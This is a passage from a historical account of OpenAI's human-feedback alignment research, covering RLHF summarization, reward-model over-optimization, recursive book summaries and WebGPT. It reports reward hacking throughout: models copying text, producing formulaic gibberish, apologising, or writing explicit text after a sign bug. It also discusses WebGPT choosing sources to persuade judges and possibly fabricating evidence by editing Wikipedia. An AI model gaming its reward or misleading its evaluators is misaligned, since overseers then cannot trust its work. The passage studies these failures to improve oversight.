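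They also looked for bias. Given sentence openings such as "The detective was a", GPT-3 was more likely to continue with a male word for 83 per cent of the 388 occupations tested. In text about race, the words accompanying "Black" were the most negative in five of the seven models they compared. The words "violent" and "terrorism" appeared more often with Islam than with other religions. The researchers had prompted the models about race and religion directly, and they counted words without regard to context, so a passage condemning slavery would also count as negative. They called the analysis preliminary and did not try to remove the biases.

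The GPT-3 paper's section on broader impacts covers misuse, bias and energy use. It does not discuss the danger that most concerned the safety team, that a system would learn to satisfy its judges instead of doing what they want. This would have been hard to study in GPT-3 because nobody had yet trained the model on human judgements.

### From predicting text to learning from people

The paper also discusses human feedback when it describes the limits of GPT-3's training. Predicting the next token gives every token equal weight, whether it is a key fact or a filler word. A useful assistant also has to pursue a goal, and a model that only predicts text has no goal beyond continuing the text plausibly. Brown and colleagues expected that larger models would run into these limits if they were trained only to predict text. They suggested learning the objective from people as one remedy, and cited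 experiments that Ziegler, Wu and other members of the safety team had already run on GPT-2.

Amodei had wanted such experiments from the beginning. According to Ngo, he told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that the aim was a language model strong enough to discuss human values with people and learn from their feedback. The simulated robots of 2017 could not hold a conversation. With GPT-2, people could for the first time compare pieces of writing by a model and use their choices to train it. The first results came out in September 2019, two months before OpenAI released GPT-2's largest version.

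## Training language models on human comparisons

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the group's 2017 method to GPT-2, with people comparing pieces of text instead of video clips. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) described the project as a step towards debate and amplification. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used larger models and much more careful human judgements.

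### From comparisons to a trained model

Both projects followed roughly the same steps:

1. The language model writes several outputs for one prompt, such as several summaries of the same post.
2. A person picks the best one.
3. A reward model learns to predict these choices. It starts as a copy of the language model, with a new final layer that gives a single score instead of predicting the next word.
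4. Another copy of the language model learns, by reinforcement learning, to write outputs that the reward model scores highly. It loses points for moving away from the original model.
5. People compare outputs from the improved model, and the cycle can repeat.

Ziegler and colleagues showed people four outputs at a time, to get more data from each reading of the prompt, while Stiennon and colleagues showed them two. An early version of the 2019 project asked people to rate outputs from 1 to 10. This worked badly because good judges used the scale differently from one another, and their standards shifted as the model's writing changed.

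For a choice between two outputs, training the reward model means minimising the average of

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ is the output the person chose, y₂ is the other output, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for y. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between the scores into a probability, and log is the natural logarithm. This is the Bradley-Terry model from the 2017 work in another form. If the chosen summary scores 1.2 and the other 0.4, the predicted chance is σ(0.8), or 69 per cent, and the loss is 0.37. If the person had chosen the other summary, the loss would have been 1.17, and training would have changed the scores more. With four outputs, the predicted probability that a person chooses a given output is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four.

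The language model then learns to maximise a reward with two parts:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training writes y in response to x, and ρ(y|x) is the same probability for the original model. The average of log(π/ρ) over the new model's outputs is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far its probabilities have moved from the original ones. The number β sets the strength of the KL penalty, the charge for this movement.

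Suppose a model could write two summaries of the same post, with these made-up values:

| Summary | Score r | log(π/ρ) | R if β = 0.05 | R if β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 14 | 0.80 | 1.36 |
| B | 2.0 | 30 | 0.50 | 1.70 |

A value of 14 means the new model is about 1.2 million times as likely as the original to write summary A. With β at 0.05, the setting for the main 2020 models, A earns the higher reward even though B has the higher score. With β at 0.01, B earns the higher reward, which is an improvement if B is the better summary. But the original model would almost never have written B, so the reward model was probably trained on few summaries like it and may have scored it incorrectly.

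When Ziegler and colleagues rewarded a GPT-2 model for positive sentiment without any penalty, it wrote strings of exclamation marks and phrases like "easily easily easily". The penalty also keeps the model from always writing the same thing.

Ziegler and colleagues also gave a formula for the model that would earn the highest possible average reward:

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If β is 0.05 and one output scores 0.1 higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is 7.4 times what it was in the original model. If it scores 0.5 higher, the ratio is 22,000 times what it was. Small errors in the reward model can therefore greatly change what the language model writes.

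### Happier and more vivid stories

The 2019 project used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In the first two tasks, the model continued short excerpts from books. People chose the most "positive and happy" continuation in one task and the most "vividly descriptive" in the other.

The researchers needed only 5,000 comparisons for each task. People preferred the new model's continuations to those of GPT-2 without human feedback 88 per cent of the time for happiness and 86 per cent for description. Models trained on 20,000 comparisons did no better. GPT-2 had already learned much about mood and description from its training text, so it may have needed the comparisons only to learn which kind of writing people wanted.

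For the happiness task, Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model to score highly on a classifier built for a similar task, recognising positive Amazon product reviews. People preferred the model trained on human choices to this one in 77 per cent of cases.

One excerpt ended with three people walking up to the counter of a police station. In all three of the trained model's continuations that the researchers printed, the policeman smiles. Readers asked to pick happy text would probably approve of each one, but they compared continuations of only one excerpt at a time, so they had little reason to object if the model used the same device for every excerpt.

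### Why the summarizer copied sentences

The other two tasks were to summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and posts from the discussion site Reddit. The articles came with highlights written for the news sites, and the posts came with their writers' own summaries, which Reddit users mark "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". The main models learned from 60,000 comparisons on each task. The researchers collected the comparisons during training, so that people always judged recent outputs.

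People then compared the new models' summaries with several alternatives:

| Alternative | New model preferred, Reddit | New model preferred, news |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without further training | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained to imitate human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| The human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The model's summaries beat human-written ones 96 per cent of the time but lost to summaries made by copying the first three sentences of the source. The model also copied most of its sentences word for word, 71 per cent of them when summarizing Reddit posts and 98 per cent when summarizing news articles.

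The model trained on human comparisons copied selectively. Its summaries of news articles began with the article's first three words 78 per cent of the time, but only 1.4 per cent of the time when the article began with an uninformative label. GPT-2 without human feedback also hardly ever copied such labels, so this is not good evidence that the reward model had learned to recognise them.

Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations for the copying. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. They had told the labellers, who were paid to compare outputs, to penalise false statements but not copying. GPT-2 sometimes copied by chance, and because those summaries were accurate, training reinforced copying. The researchers checked each model's summaries of 30 Reddit posts and 30 news articles. The copying model was accurate on 26 posts and 29 articles. The model that imitated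 human-written summaries was accurate on only 8 and 19, because it often swapped names or combined sentences wrongly.

The second explanation is that the labellers wanted to work quickly and took a shortcut. Checking whether a sentence appears in the article is much faster than checking whether a paraphrase is true. This would explain why they preferred copied sentences even to the human-written summaries, which the researchers considered accurate and better at capturing the main point. When asked to pick the best of four Reddit summaries, where guessing would give 25 per cent agreement, two researchers agreed 61 per cent of the time, but a researcher and a labeller agreed only 38 per cent of the time.

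The later project suggests that the labellers had some reason for their preference on news articles. Stiennon and colleagues again found that people preferred an article's first three sentences to the published highlights. To find out why, they examined the 20 cases, out of 143, with the strongest preference for the copied sentences. In 13, the highlights left out a key point, often because their writers assumed that readers had seen the headline. In 10, the highlights included information that was not in the article. On Reddit posts, however, better-trained labellers gave copied sentences low marks, so the shortcut remains a likely explanation there. The comparison is not exact, because the later project also excluded many of the worst Reddit summaries.

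Like the 2017 robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object, the copying model did what its judges rewarded. The copying model's judges had all the information they needed, but checking it took time.

### A reversed sign

During the 2019 project, a code change accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually produce gibberish, because the model would be rewarded for moving away from ordinary English. But the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, which cancelled that effect. The model kept writing natural English while being trained to produce the text people would like least.

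The instructions for the happiness task told labellers to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when given an innocent excerpt. The researchers were asleep while it trained and found out only when training finished. They suggested that any labeller should be able to halt a training run, as workers at Toyota can stop the production line by pulling a cord.

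The labellers had judged correctly throughout, but the software rewarded the model for text they disapproved of. The KL penalty could not prevent this because it keeps text close to ordinary language, which includes plenty of offensive text.

### Training the labellers

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that poor data had limited the quality of their summaries. Collecting judgements during training made the problem worse. Labels had to come back within about 30 minutes, and the team often noticed a drop in label quality only after a run was over. They recommended working in batches, with each round collecting many comparisons, training the reward model, and then keeping it fixed while the language model learns.

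Stiennon and colleagues adopted this plan and put much more effort into the labellers. They used about 80 contractors, according to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, and paid them by the hour so that they had no reason to rush. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves and used their disagreements to write the instructions. New labellers went through paid training, in which they sometimes immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, discussed disagreements in video calls and dismissed the worst performers.

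Labellers wrote down what they understood from each summary before reading the post. Someone who has just read the post can fill in what a vague summary leaves out, so this step exposed ambiguities that labellers might otherwise have missed.

On a sample of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time. Over all the training data, labellers' agreement with researchers was estimated at 73 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2019, because guessing between two summaries would give 50 per cent agreement. But in 2019 labellers had agreed with researchers much less often than researchers agreed with each other, and now the two rates were about the same.

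A majority vote of three labellers matched the researchers 77 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a single labeller. The team still usually asked only one person per comparison, preferring more comparisons to more reliable ones. Leaving out the labellers who agreed least with the researchers did not improve the reward model.

### Summaries that people preferred

The 2020 project used GPT-3-style models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. The researchers started with about 3 million Reddit posts and kept 123,169 whose human-written summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long. About two thirds of these posts were about relationships. The models first learned to imitate the human-written summaries, and the resulting version served as the original model, ρ, in the KL penalty. The reward models learned from 64,832 comparisons.

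People preferred summaries from the smaller model trained on human feedback to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. The figure was 43 per cent for a model ten times as large that had only been trained to imitate human-written summaries. It was 70 per cent for the larger model trained on human feedback. Labellers gave 45 per cent of that model's summaries the highest overall mark, compared with 23 per cent of the human-written ones.

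Part of this advantage came from length. Labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, so the models wrote up to the limit. Correcting statistically for length lowered the larger model's figure from 70 to 65 per cent. The human-written summaries were also a modest standard, since Reddit users had written them for their own posts rather than as professional work.

The models could summarize news articles too, although all their human feedback concerned Reddit posts:

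| Source of the news summary | Average mark out of 7 | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B model, human feedback on Reddit posts | 5.25 | 175 |
| 6.7B model, imitation of Reddit summaries | 4.41 | 127 |
| 6.7B model, imitation of news highlights | 5.40 | 300 |
| Published highlights | 5.54 | 314 |
| First three sentences of the article | 6.23 | 475 |

The model trained on Reddit feedback nearly matched the one trained on news highlights, though its summaries were little more than half as long. OpenAI reported that the Reddit-trained model would beat the published highlights at equal length, but this claim is less certain because the model wrote few summaries that long. Its result on news articles still suggests that it had learned something about summaries in general, not just what readers like in summaries of relationship advice.

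In *on learning to summarize*, a LessWrong commentary, the blogger nostalgebraist questioned the evaluation. The people who judged the final summaries were apparently the same people whose choices had trained the model, so one would expect them to prefer its summaries to those of other models. Ziegler and colleagues had called this kind of evaluation "perilous" in their earlier work. The objection is weaker for the 2020 results because the researchers' judgements provide a partial check. In the final evaluation, labellers agreed with researchers 73 per cent of the time, as often as with each other, so the labellers did not seem to share a taste that the researchers lacked.

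Nostalgebraist also asked whether reinforcement learning was necessary, since a person reading that Paris is the capital of Canada could mark the word "Canada" as wrong instead of rejecting the whole text and relying on two models to learn which part was wrong. The 2020 experiments do not resolve this question or show what the same money would have achieved if spent on good human-written summaries for the model to imitate. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that they had not made the latter comparison, which they said would have cost too much. Their own method was also expensive, requiring thousands of hours of labellers' time and about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning for the larger model.

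It is also unclear why the second project went so much better than the first, because the researchers changed several things at once. The 2020 project used better labels and larger models, and those models started from a version that could already summarize. One reader of the commentary guessed that the labels and model size mattered most.

### Over-optimization

The reward model learned from a limited set of summaries, and training rewarded the language model for finding others that the reward model overrated. To see how soon this would become a problem, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models against an earlier version of their reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty. People then compared these models' summaries with the human-written ones.

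With light optimization against the reward model, people liked the summaries more. With further optimization, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people's actual preference fell behind and then declined, until the two were negatively correlated. Pushing a reward model's score so high that people like the outputs less is called over-optimization. OpenAI reported that the best summaries scored about the same as the top 1 per cent of human-written ones, and that summaries with higher scores were worse.

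Three of the models trained against this reward model show how the penalty controls the distance from the original:

| β | KL divergence | How much likelier a typical output has become |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8 | about 45 times |
| 0.07 | 9.4 | about 12,000 times |
| 0.05 | 19.0 | about 180 million times |

The two final models, trained against newer reward models, ended at 18 for the smaller one and 14 for the larger. The most over-optimized model whose outputs the researchers published had reached 250, which makes a typical output more than 10¹⁰⁸ times as likely as it was before. In one of the posts, a man of 28 asks whether it is too late to take up gymnastics. A normally trained model wrote that a "28yo guy would like to get into gymnastics for the first time". The over-optimized model's summary began:

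> 28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???

The summary then complained about negative effects and ended with a rude demand for change and the word "pls". The model used nearly the same formula for posts about a broken fridge, an unpaid share of the rent and a secretive girlfriend. The summaries still conveyed roughly what each post was about.

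Tests of the final reward models suggest where such habits come from. The models were good at detecting important errors. When the researchers swapped the people's roles in a summary, the larger model preferred the correct version about 97 per cent of the time. But when someone had improved a summary by shortening it, the same model preferred the improved version only about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for people. For posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice, the smaller model preferred summaries with "What should I do?" added at the end about two times in three. Most of its training posts did ask for advice, which may also explain why the over-optimized summaries contained pleas for help.

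The same problem affects simpler measures. ROUGE, a standard automatic score for summaries, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one. Stiennon and colleagues picked the highest-scoring summaries from larger and larger sets. Quality peaked earlier, and at a much lower level, when they picked by ROUGE than when they picked by their reward models' scores. A learned reward was therefore the better target, though quality also fell when it was optimized too far.

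*Compendium of problems with RLHF* retells Christiano's story of another over-optimized model at OpenAI, which was rewarded for positive sentiment. The model apparently learned that wedding parties were the most positive subject, and it turned every prompt into a description of one. Unlike the gymnastics summary, a wedding scene can be good English, so a reader who sees only one output might not notice anything wrong.

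### How far a reward model can be trusted

Two years later, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect more precisely. Asking people about thousands of models would have been too expensive, so they let a fixed "gold" reward model play the part of the people. Other reward models learned from its choices, and language models trained against those. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward after reinforcement learning followed the curve

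R(d) = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. The curve rises, peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and then falls. For example, if a is three times b, the true reward peaks at a KL divergence of about 55. Half of the gain is gone by 250, and all of it by about 400. Larger reward models moved the curve in a predictable way. Larger language models started with better outputs and gained less from the training, but they over-optimized by about the same amount.

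Gao and colleagues also found that, for a given distance from the original model, the KL penalty raised the score from the imperfect reward model but did not measurably raise the true reward. In their experiments, the penalty could keep a model from moving too far from the original, as stopping the training early would, but it did not help the model find better outputs within that distance.

Later researchers tried to avoid the problem by removing the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without reinforcement learning. This method is simpler and often works as well. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that quality still rises and then falls, and that the curve above fits the results. This suggests that the problem comes from generalising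 from a limited set of comparisons, with or without a separate reward model.

Reward models can be retrained on new comparisons as the language model changes, as in 2017 and 2019. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimization, but each round brings a smaller gain. The survey also reports that reward models that reason before giving a score are better at predicting preferences on test questions, but that this advantage shrinks and often reverses once a language model trains against them. Accuracy on ordinary outputs is thus a poor guide to how well a reward model will work in training a language model.

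Over-optimization remains a problem. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The language model learned to exploit this, apologising persistently until training collapsed. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that researchers have usually taken the reward model as given, without asking how much optimization a particular set of comparisons can support. For now, developers have to find the limit by testing, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises them to check a finished system against new human judgements instead of relying on its reward score.

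### From summaries to chatbots

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) recounts that OpenAI used the same procedure in 2022 to train GPT-3 to follow written instructions, and that people preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to a 175-billion-parameter model without such training. The sequence it describes as typical in 2026 is still the one from 2019. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) likewise calls RLHF a standard method for diverse and subjective tasks. Such tasks, like writing and conversation, have no answer key to supply the reward.

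### A task that people could judge

Summaries were easy to oversee. A Reddit post in the 2020 project had at most 512 tokens, so a labeller could read all of it and see whether a summary was accurate. Stiennon and colleagues noted that made-up facts in a summary are also fairly easy to spot and do little harm. They chose summarization to make short-term progress on a task that researchers had long studied, and because the quality of a summary is hard to measure without human judgement. They used Reddit posts instead of news because copying a few sentences from a news article already works very well as a summary.

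The researchers' quality checks also depended on the task being easy. In 2019, they discovered that labellers were rewarding copied sentences, which was possible because the researchers could read the summaries themselves and disagree. In 2020, they could train new labellers because they knew what a good summary looked like. If a task is too hard for the researchers as well, high agreement might only mean that everyone makes the same mistake. A reward model would learn that mistake, and comparing the model with human judgement would not reveal it.

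The experiments showed that a language model can learn a fairly subtle human standard from comparisons, and that the standard it learns depends heavily on how carefully people judge. They also produced a clear case of a system scoring well on its reward model with outputs that anyone could see had become worse. Stiennon and colleagues expected mistakes to become harder to spot as AI systems grew more capable. They left tasks that people cannot easily evaluate for later work, and suggested training AI systems to help people evaluate them quickly and accurately.

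## Summarizing books and answering questions with a browser

The labellers for OpenAI's next summarization project needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book, and over an hour more to summarize it. At that rate, collecting tens of thousands of judgements about whole books was impractical. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a model to summarize novels that the people training it did not have to read. This was the team's first use of task splitting with a large language model. Six of the seven people Hilton counted in the Reflection team were authors, along with Jan Leike, who had come from DeepMind that year and managed the team with Christiano.

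### A tree of summaries

A program cuts the book into short passages, where possible at chapter breaks or blank lines. The model summarizes each passage, then summarizes groups of those summaries, and continues until only one is left:

| Level | What the model summarizes | Maximum length of each summary | Summaries per book |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | About 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens | About 200 |
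| Second | 10 to 13 first-level summaries | 192 tokens | About 20 |
| Higher | 2 to 8 summaries from the level below | 384 tokens | A few, ending in one |

Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books* shows how the model summarized *Romeo and Juliet* in stages. The model reduced the play's 25,433 words to 72 summaries totaling 5,809 words, then to 7 summaries totaling 692 words, and finally to one summary of 116 words.

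One model does every step, because summarizing a list of summaries is much like summarizing a page of a novel. A passage from the middle of a book may make little sense alone, so the model also receives as many of its summaries of earlier parts, at the same level, as fit in its input.

### Judging a step without reading the book

A labeller judged each summary only against the text the model had been given for that step. At the first level, the labeller read one passage, which took about two and a half minutes. At the second level, the labeller read at most about 1,700 tokens of summaries instead of the 6,000 to 8,000 tokens of the book they covered. Labellers also had to judge how well a summary used its length, because in 2020 they had tended to prefer longer ones.

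The training built up from the bottom of the tree:

1. Labellers wrote summaries of passages from the beginnings of books, and a GPT-3 model learned to imitate them.
2. Labellers compared pairs of the model's summaries, and the model learned from their choices by RLHF, as in 2020.
3. Once the first-level summaries looked reasonable, the researchers added the first second-level summary of each book.
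4. Finally, they trained the model on steps from the whole tree.

The researchers worked in this order because every higher step takes the model's own summaries as input. If those summaries are muddled, labellers waste time on the higher steps and agree with one another less.

The fourth stage added little. Models trained only on the opening part of each tree summarized whole books about as well as models trained on all of it. Among the largest models trained on full trees, the last was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues had no good explanation and could not rule out a bug.

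They also tested whether a model learned more from people's comparisons of summaries than from additional summaries written by the same people, a test the 2020 project had considered too expensive. With a 6-billion-parameter model and first-level passages, 5,000 written summaries plus 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as 10,000 written summaries. With twice as much data, 10,000 of each clearly beat 20,000 written summaries. A comparison took 1.8 minutes on average and a written summary took 6.5, so the advantage per hour of work was even larger.

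### Ratings from people who had read the books

For the final test, the researchers chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which had been available when GPT-3 was trained. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The labellers agreed nearly 80 per cent of the time about which of two model summaries was better.

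The models had 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Just over 5 per cent of the best large model's summaries received a score of 6, which OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) describes as similar to the average human-written summary. Just over 15 per cent received a 5. On average, the model's summaries were still much worse than those written by people. Training on human comparisons improved the larger model significantly over imitation alone, and improved the smaller model less.

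On BookSum, a public collection of books with reference summaries, the large models beat all earlier systems:

| System | ROUGE-1 (shared words) | BERTScore (similarity of meaning) |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier model, trained on BookSum | 39.5 | 0.060 |
| 6B model | 36.8 | 0.125 |
| 175B model, trained on the openings of trees | 43.2 | 0.178 |
| Sentences chosen by consulting the reference summary | 46.6 | 0.082 |

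These scores are for the summaries one level below the top, joined together, because the final summaries were much shorter than the references.

Another test, NarrativeQA, consists of questions about books and film scripts. A separate question-answering model given only the summaries scored 21.6 on a version of ROUGE, compared with 32.0 for the best earlier system. OpenAI initially overstated this result and corrected the claim after learning of the earlier work.

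Both public tests are less reliable than the ratings, because GPT-3's training text may have included the books or discussions of them. GPT-3 answered the NarrativeQA questions extremely well without being given any summary. When the researchers gave the summarizing model a version of *Harry Potter* with many characters renamed, it still changed "you-know-who" back to Voldemort. The ratings of new books largely avoid this problem, though the model still added characters from the *Hunger Games* trilogy to a summary of its prequel.

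### What the tree lost

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants a dance, but the model had only the passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". A labeller judging the next level would see a proposal in the input and have no reason to object if the summary repeated it. The final summary can therefore misdescribe the book even if each step is faithful to its input. Consistent with this, whole-book summaries were rated significantly lower than the summaries at any single step.

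Errors from separate passages can also contradict each other. In the novel *In an Instant*, the narrator, Finn, dies in a crash and watches her family and friends as a ghost. One of the model's summaries never mentions Finn, and in it her friend Mo dies in the crash and later attends a wedding. Readers gave it 2 out of 7. Confusion between characters was the problem labellers reported most often, and long dialogues and unclear pronouns made it worse.

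Summaries also lose things that don't look important in any single passage. In a mystery, a detail in chapter two may matter only once the reader knows the ending. A growing resentment may show in dozens of small remarks, each too minor for a summary of its chapter. Labellers complained that summaries listed events and missed the point of the story. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* did not mention that he became president. But all six non-fiction books were among the 11 whose summaries had the highest average ratings, perhaps because non-fiction depends less on plot.

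The tree makes some mistakes easy to find. If a summary contains a strange claim, a person can trace it back to the passage it came from. An omission is harder to find, because nothing in the final summary points to what is missing.

### How far this tests factored cognition

The book study gives the factored cognition hypothesis partial support. People who judged small steps trained a model to do a task that would have taken any of them more than a day, and other people who did read the books judged some of its summaries to be good. This check is valuable because it will not be possible for tasks that nobody can do in full.

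It is less clear how much the failures count against the hypothesis. Some came from dividing the book, and others from GPT-3's limited ability to summarize or from the difficulties with training. Having people write every summary in the tree would help separate these causes, but Wu and colleagues considered that too expensive. They also did not train a model on whole books for comparison, which they thought would probably be infeasible.

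The program also divided the books very crudely, splitting each one by length and setting the same task every time. A reader who met an unfamiliar name in chapter 20 could ask a helper who had read the earlier chapters about it, but the model had no way to ask. Choosing such questions is the central skill in iterated amplification, and neither a person nor a model practised it here. The researchers also did not train a model to produce the final summary directly from the book, the step in amplification that would let the cycle repeat.

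In a small side experiment, the researchers added a specific question to every step and asked the model to answer it or to summarize whatever was relevant. They judged that 29 of 100 questions could be answered correctly from the final text, compared with 10 when the model wrote ordinary summaries. But the model had to work through the whole tree again for each question.

Wu and colleagues also wanted labellers to consult the original text whenever the summaries seemed confused, but decided against it because GPT-3 could not take in enough text at once and because it would have complicated the labellers' work. By 2026 leading models could read an entire novel at once and summarize it without the tree, but a labeller still needed more than 12 hours to read one.

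### A model that quotes its sources

Some answers are quick to read but hard to check. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) found in *WebGPT* that judging a factual claim often takes expertise, even with a search engine. They had the model collect evidence from the web so that a judge could check whether the evidence supported the answer.

The model used a text-only browser. At each step it received the question, part of the current page and a summary of its past actions, and replied with a command such as searching Bing, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. The browser saved each quotation with the page's title and web domain. When the model stopped browsing, it wrote a paragraph-length answer from the quotations, with numbered references. The browser blocked Reddit and Quora to prevent the model from copying answers from those sites.

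Nearly all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers trained GPT-3 models with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters:

1. **Imitation:** People answered about 6,000 questions using the same browser, and the models learned to copy their commands and answers.
2. **Reward model:** People compared pairs of answers, and a reward model learned from about 16,000 of these comparisons.
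3. **Selection:** The model answered each question up to 64 times, and the program kept the answer with the highest score from the reward model.

They also tried reinforcement learning, which helped less than using a reward model to select the best of 64 answers. People preferred the large model's answers after reinforcement learning to its answers after imitation alone 58 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for the best of 64. Adding reinforcement learning to selection brought little further benefit. With 64 attempts, the model can visit many more websites, and the reward model can evaluate what it found. However, each answer then requires 64 browsing sessions.

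Labellers took about ten minutes to compare two answers. They rated how trustworthy each source was, marked how well it supported each claim, and then decided which answer was more useful overall. They counted a claim as supported if a reliable source backed it or it was common knowledge, and they did not have to do their own research. Labellers agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time and with the researchers 74 per cent of the time.

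### Results against people and Reddit

Judges preferred the best model's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56 per cent of the time. A model that only imitated the demonstrators would not be expected to exceed 50 per cent, so the use of human comparisons had probably improved its answers.

Judges preferred the model's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69 per cent of the time. The researchers removed the references from the model's answers and hired new judges, giving them only brief instructions. Nakano and colleagues considered this result less meaningful than the first because many Reddit questions get only a few hasty answers, and because people on that forum want original explanations in simple words, which the judges were not told to look for.

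The researchers also tested WebGPT on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. The best model's answers were true 75 per cent of the time, and both true and informative 54 per cent of the time. This was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, GPT-3 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, while WebGPT answered that you might cut yourself. But WebGPT also relied on an unreliable source in answering that you can make a wish come true "by the power of thought".

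### Sources chosen to persuade

References make an answer easier to check, but the model selects which ones the judge sees. Nakano and colleagues warned that their training rewards a model for picking sources that labellers will find convincing, even if most of the evidence points the other way. A labeller who checks every quotation can confirm that the sources support the answer without learning what the model left out. The book labellers similarly saw only what the model had kept from the level below.

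The researchers saw early signs that WebGPT tended to accept whatever a question assumed. They wrote three questions about each of 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions: one sceptical, one neutral, and one that took the false belief for granted, such as "Why did the government fake the moon landing?" The third kind seemed to draw inaccurate answers more often, although the models generally rejected the false beliefs more often than they endorsed them. With only 60 questions, the researchers drew no firm conclusion. They also worried that citations would make users trust wrong answers more.

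In its announcement, OpenAI said that citing sources would eventually not be enough, and that it hoped to use methods like debate. A second model could look for evidence the first had left out. This would help only if the judge could weigh the two sets of sources, and the researchers had already found it hard to write rules for which sources to trust.

A more capable model might also create its own evidence. Nakano and colleagues pointed out that a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia and then cite the page, and that reinforcement learning would probably reward this if the model happened to try it. WebGPT could only search and follow existing links, and they judged it far too weak to get around that limit. They argued that developers should have to meet a higher standard of proof before giving stronger models access to the web, even during training.

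### The alignment team's part in WebGPT

Barnes and Christiano suggested the WebGPT project, and Amodei had suggested working on factual errors in language models. Reiichiro Nakano, Jacob Hilton, Suchir Balaji and John Schulman led the project, ran the experiments and wrote the paper. From the Reflection team, Wu contributed to the code, Wu and Ouyang advised throughout, and Ziegler commented on drafts. *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* presents WebGPT as an early attempt to build models that are useful and rarely make careless false statements, as practice for aligning more powerful systems. In *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, Hilton listed both WebGPT and the book study as alignment research, though others dispute that label for WebGPT.

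According to *What just happened?*, WebGPT was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which apparently inherited much of its code. A researcher from that period described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", because it kept the question-and-answer format and the training on human feedback but dropped the unreliable browsing. ChatGPT and its competitors later added web search, and by 2026 they routinely linked to their sources.

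## Disagreements over scaling, safety and OpenAI's direction

Since 2023, people who worked in or near the alignment group have argued in public about whether the group made AI safer or mainly made it arrive sooner. Few internal documents from 2017 to 2021 are public, so much of the evidence is later recollection, private notes that journalists have seen, or one participant's report of what another told him.

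### The case for building stronger models

Amodei explained his reasons at the time, in remarks that Karen Hao recorded in 2019 and published in her book *Empire of AI*. He wanted a model that could discuss human values, and he also wanted OpenAI to practise on systems that "present at least some of the opportunities and difficulties of AGI". He hoped that if OpenAI handled those well, it would be ready for AGI itself.

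According to Hao's second-hand account, Amodei argued after GPT-2 that OpenAI should build larger models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, and Altman agreed. This would give OpenAI more time before a competitor had anything similar. Some researchers wanted to grow the models gradually, which they thought would be more scientific and predictable. Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 graphics processors that Microsoft was about to supply, at a time when a few dozen was still considered a large number. Ngo writes in *What just happened?* that, as he understands it, Amodei also hoped to increase OpenAI's lead over China.

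In *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby quotes Irving, who supported scaling, recalling years later that the team had struggled to make language models follow instructions and then decided, "OK, let's just make the language models stronger." Mallaby also describes "Language Is Enough", a paper that Irving wrote at OpenAI and reproduced at DeepMind. It argued that a model could learn a great deal about the world from text because the people who wrote the text had lived in that world.

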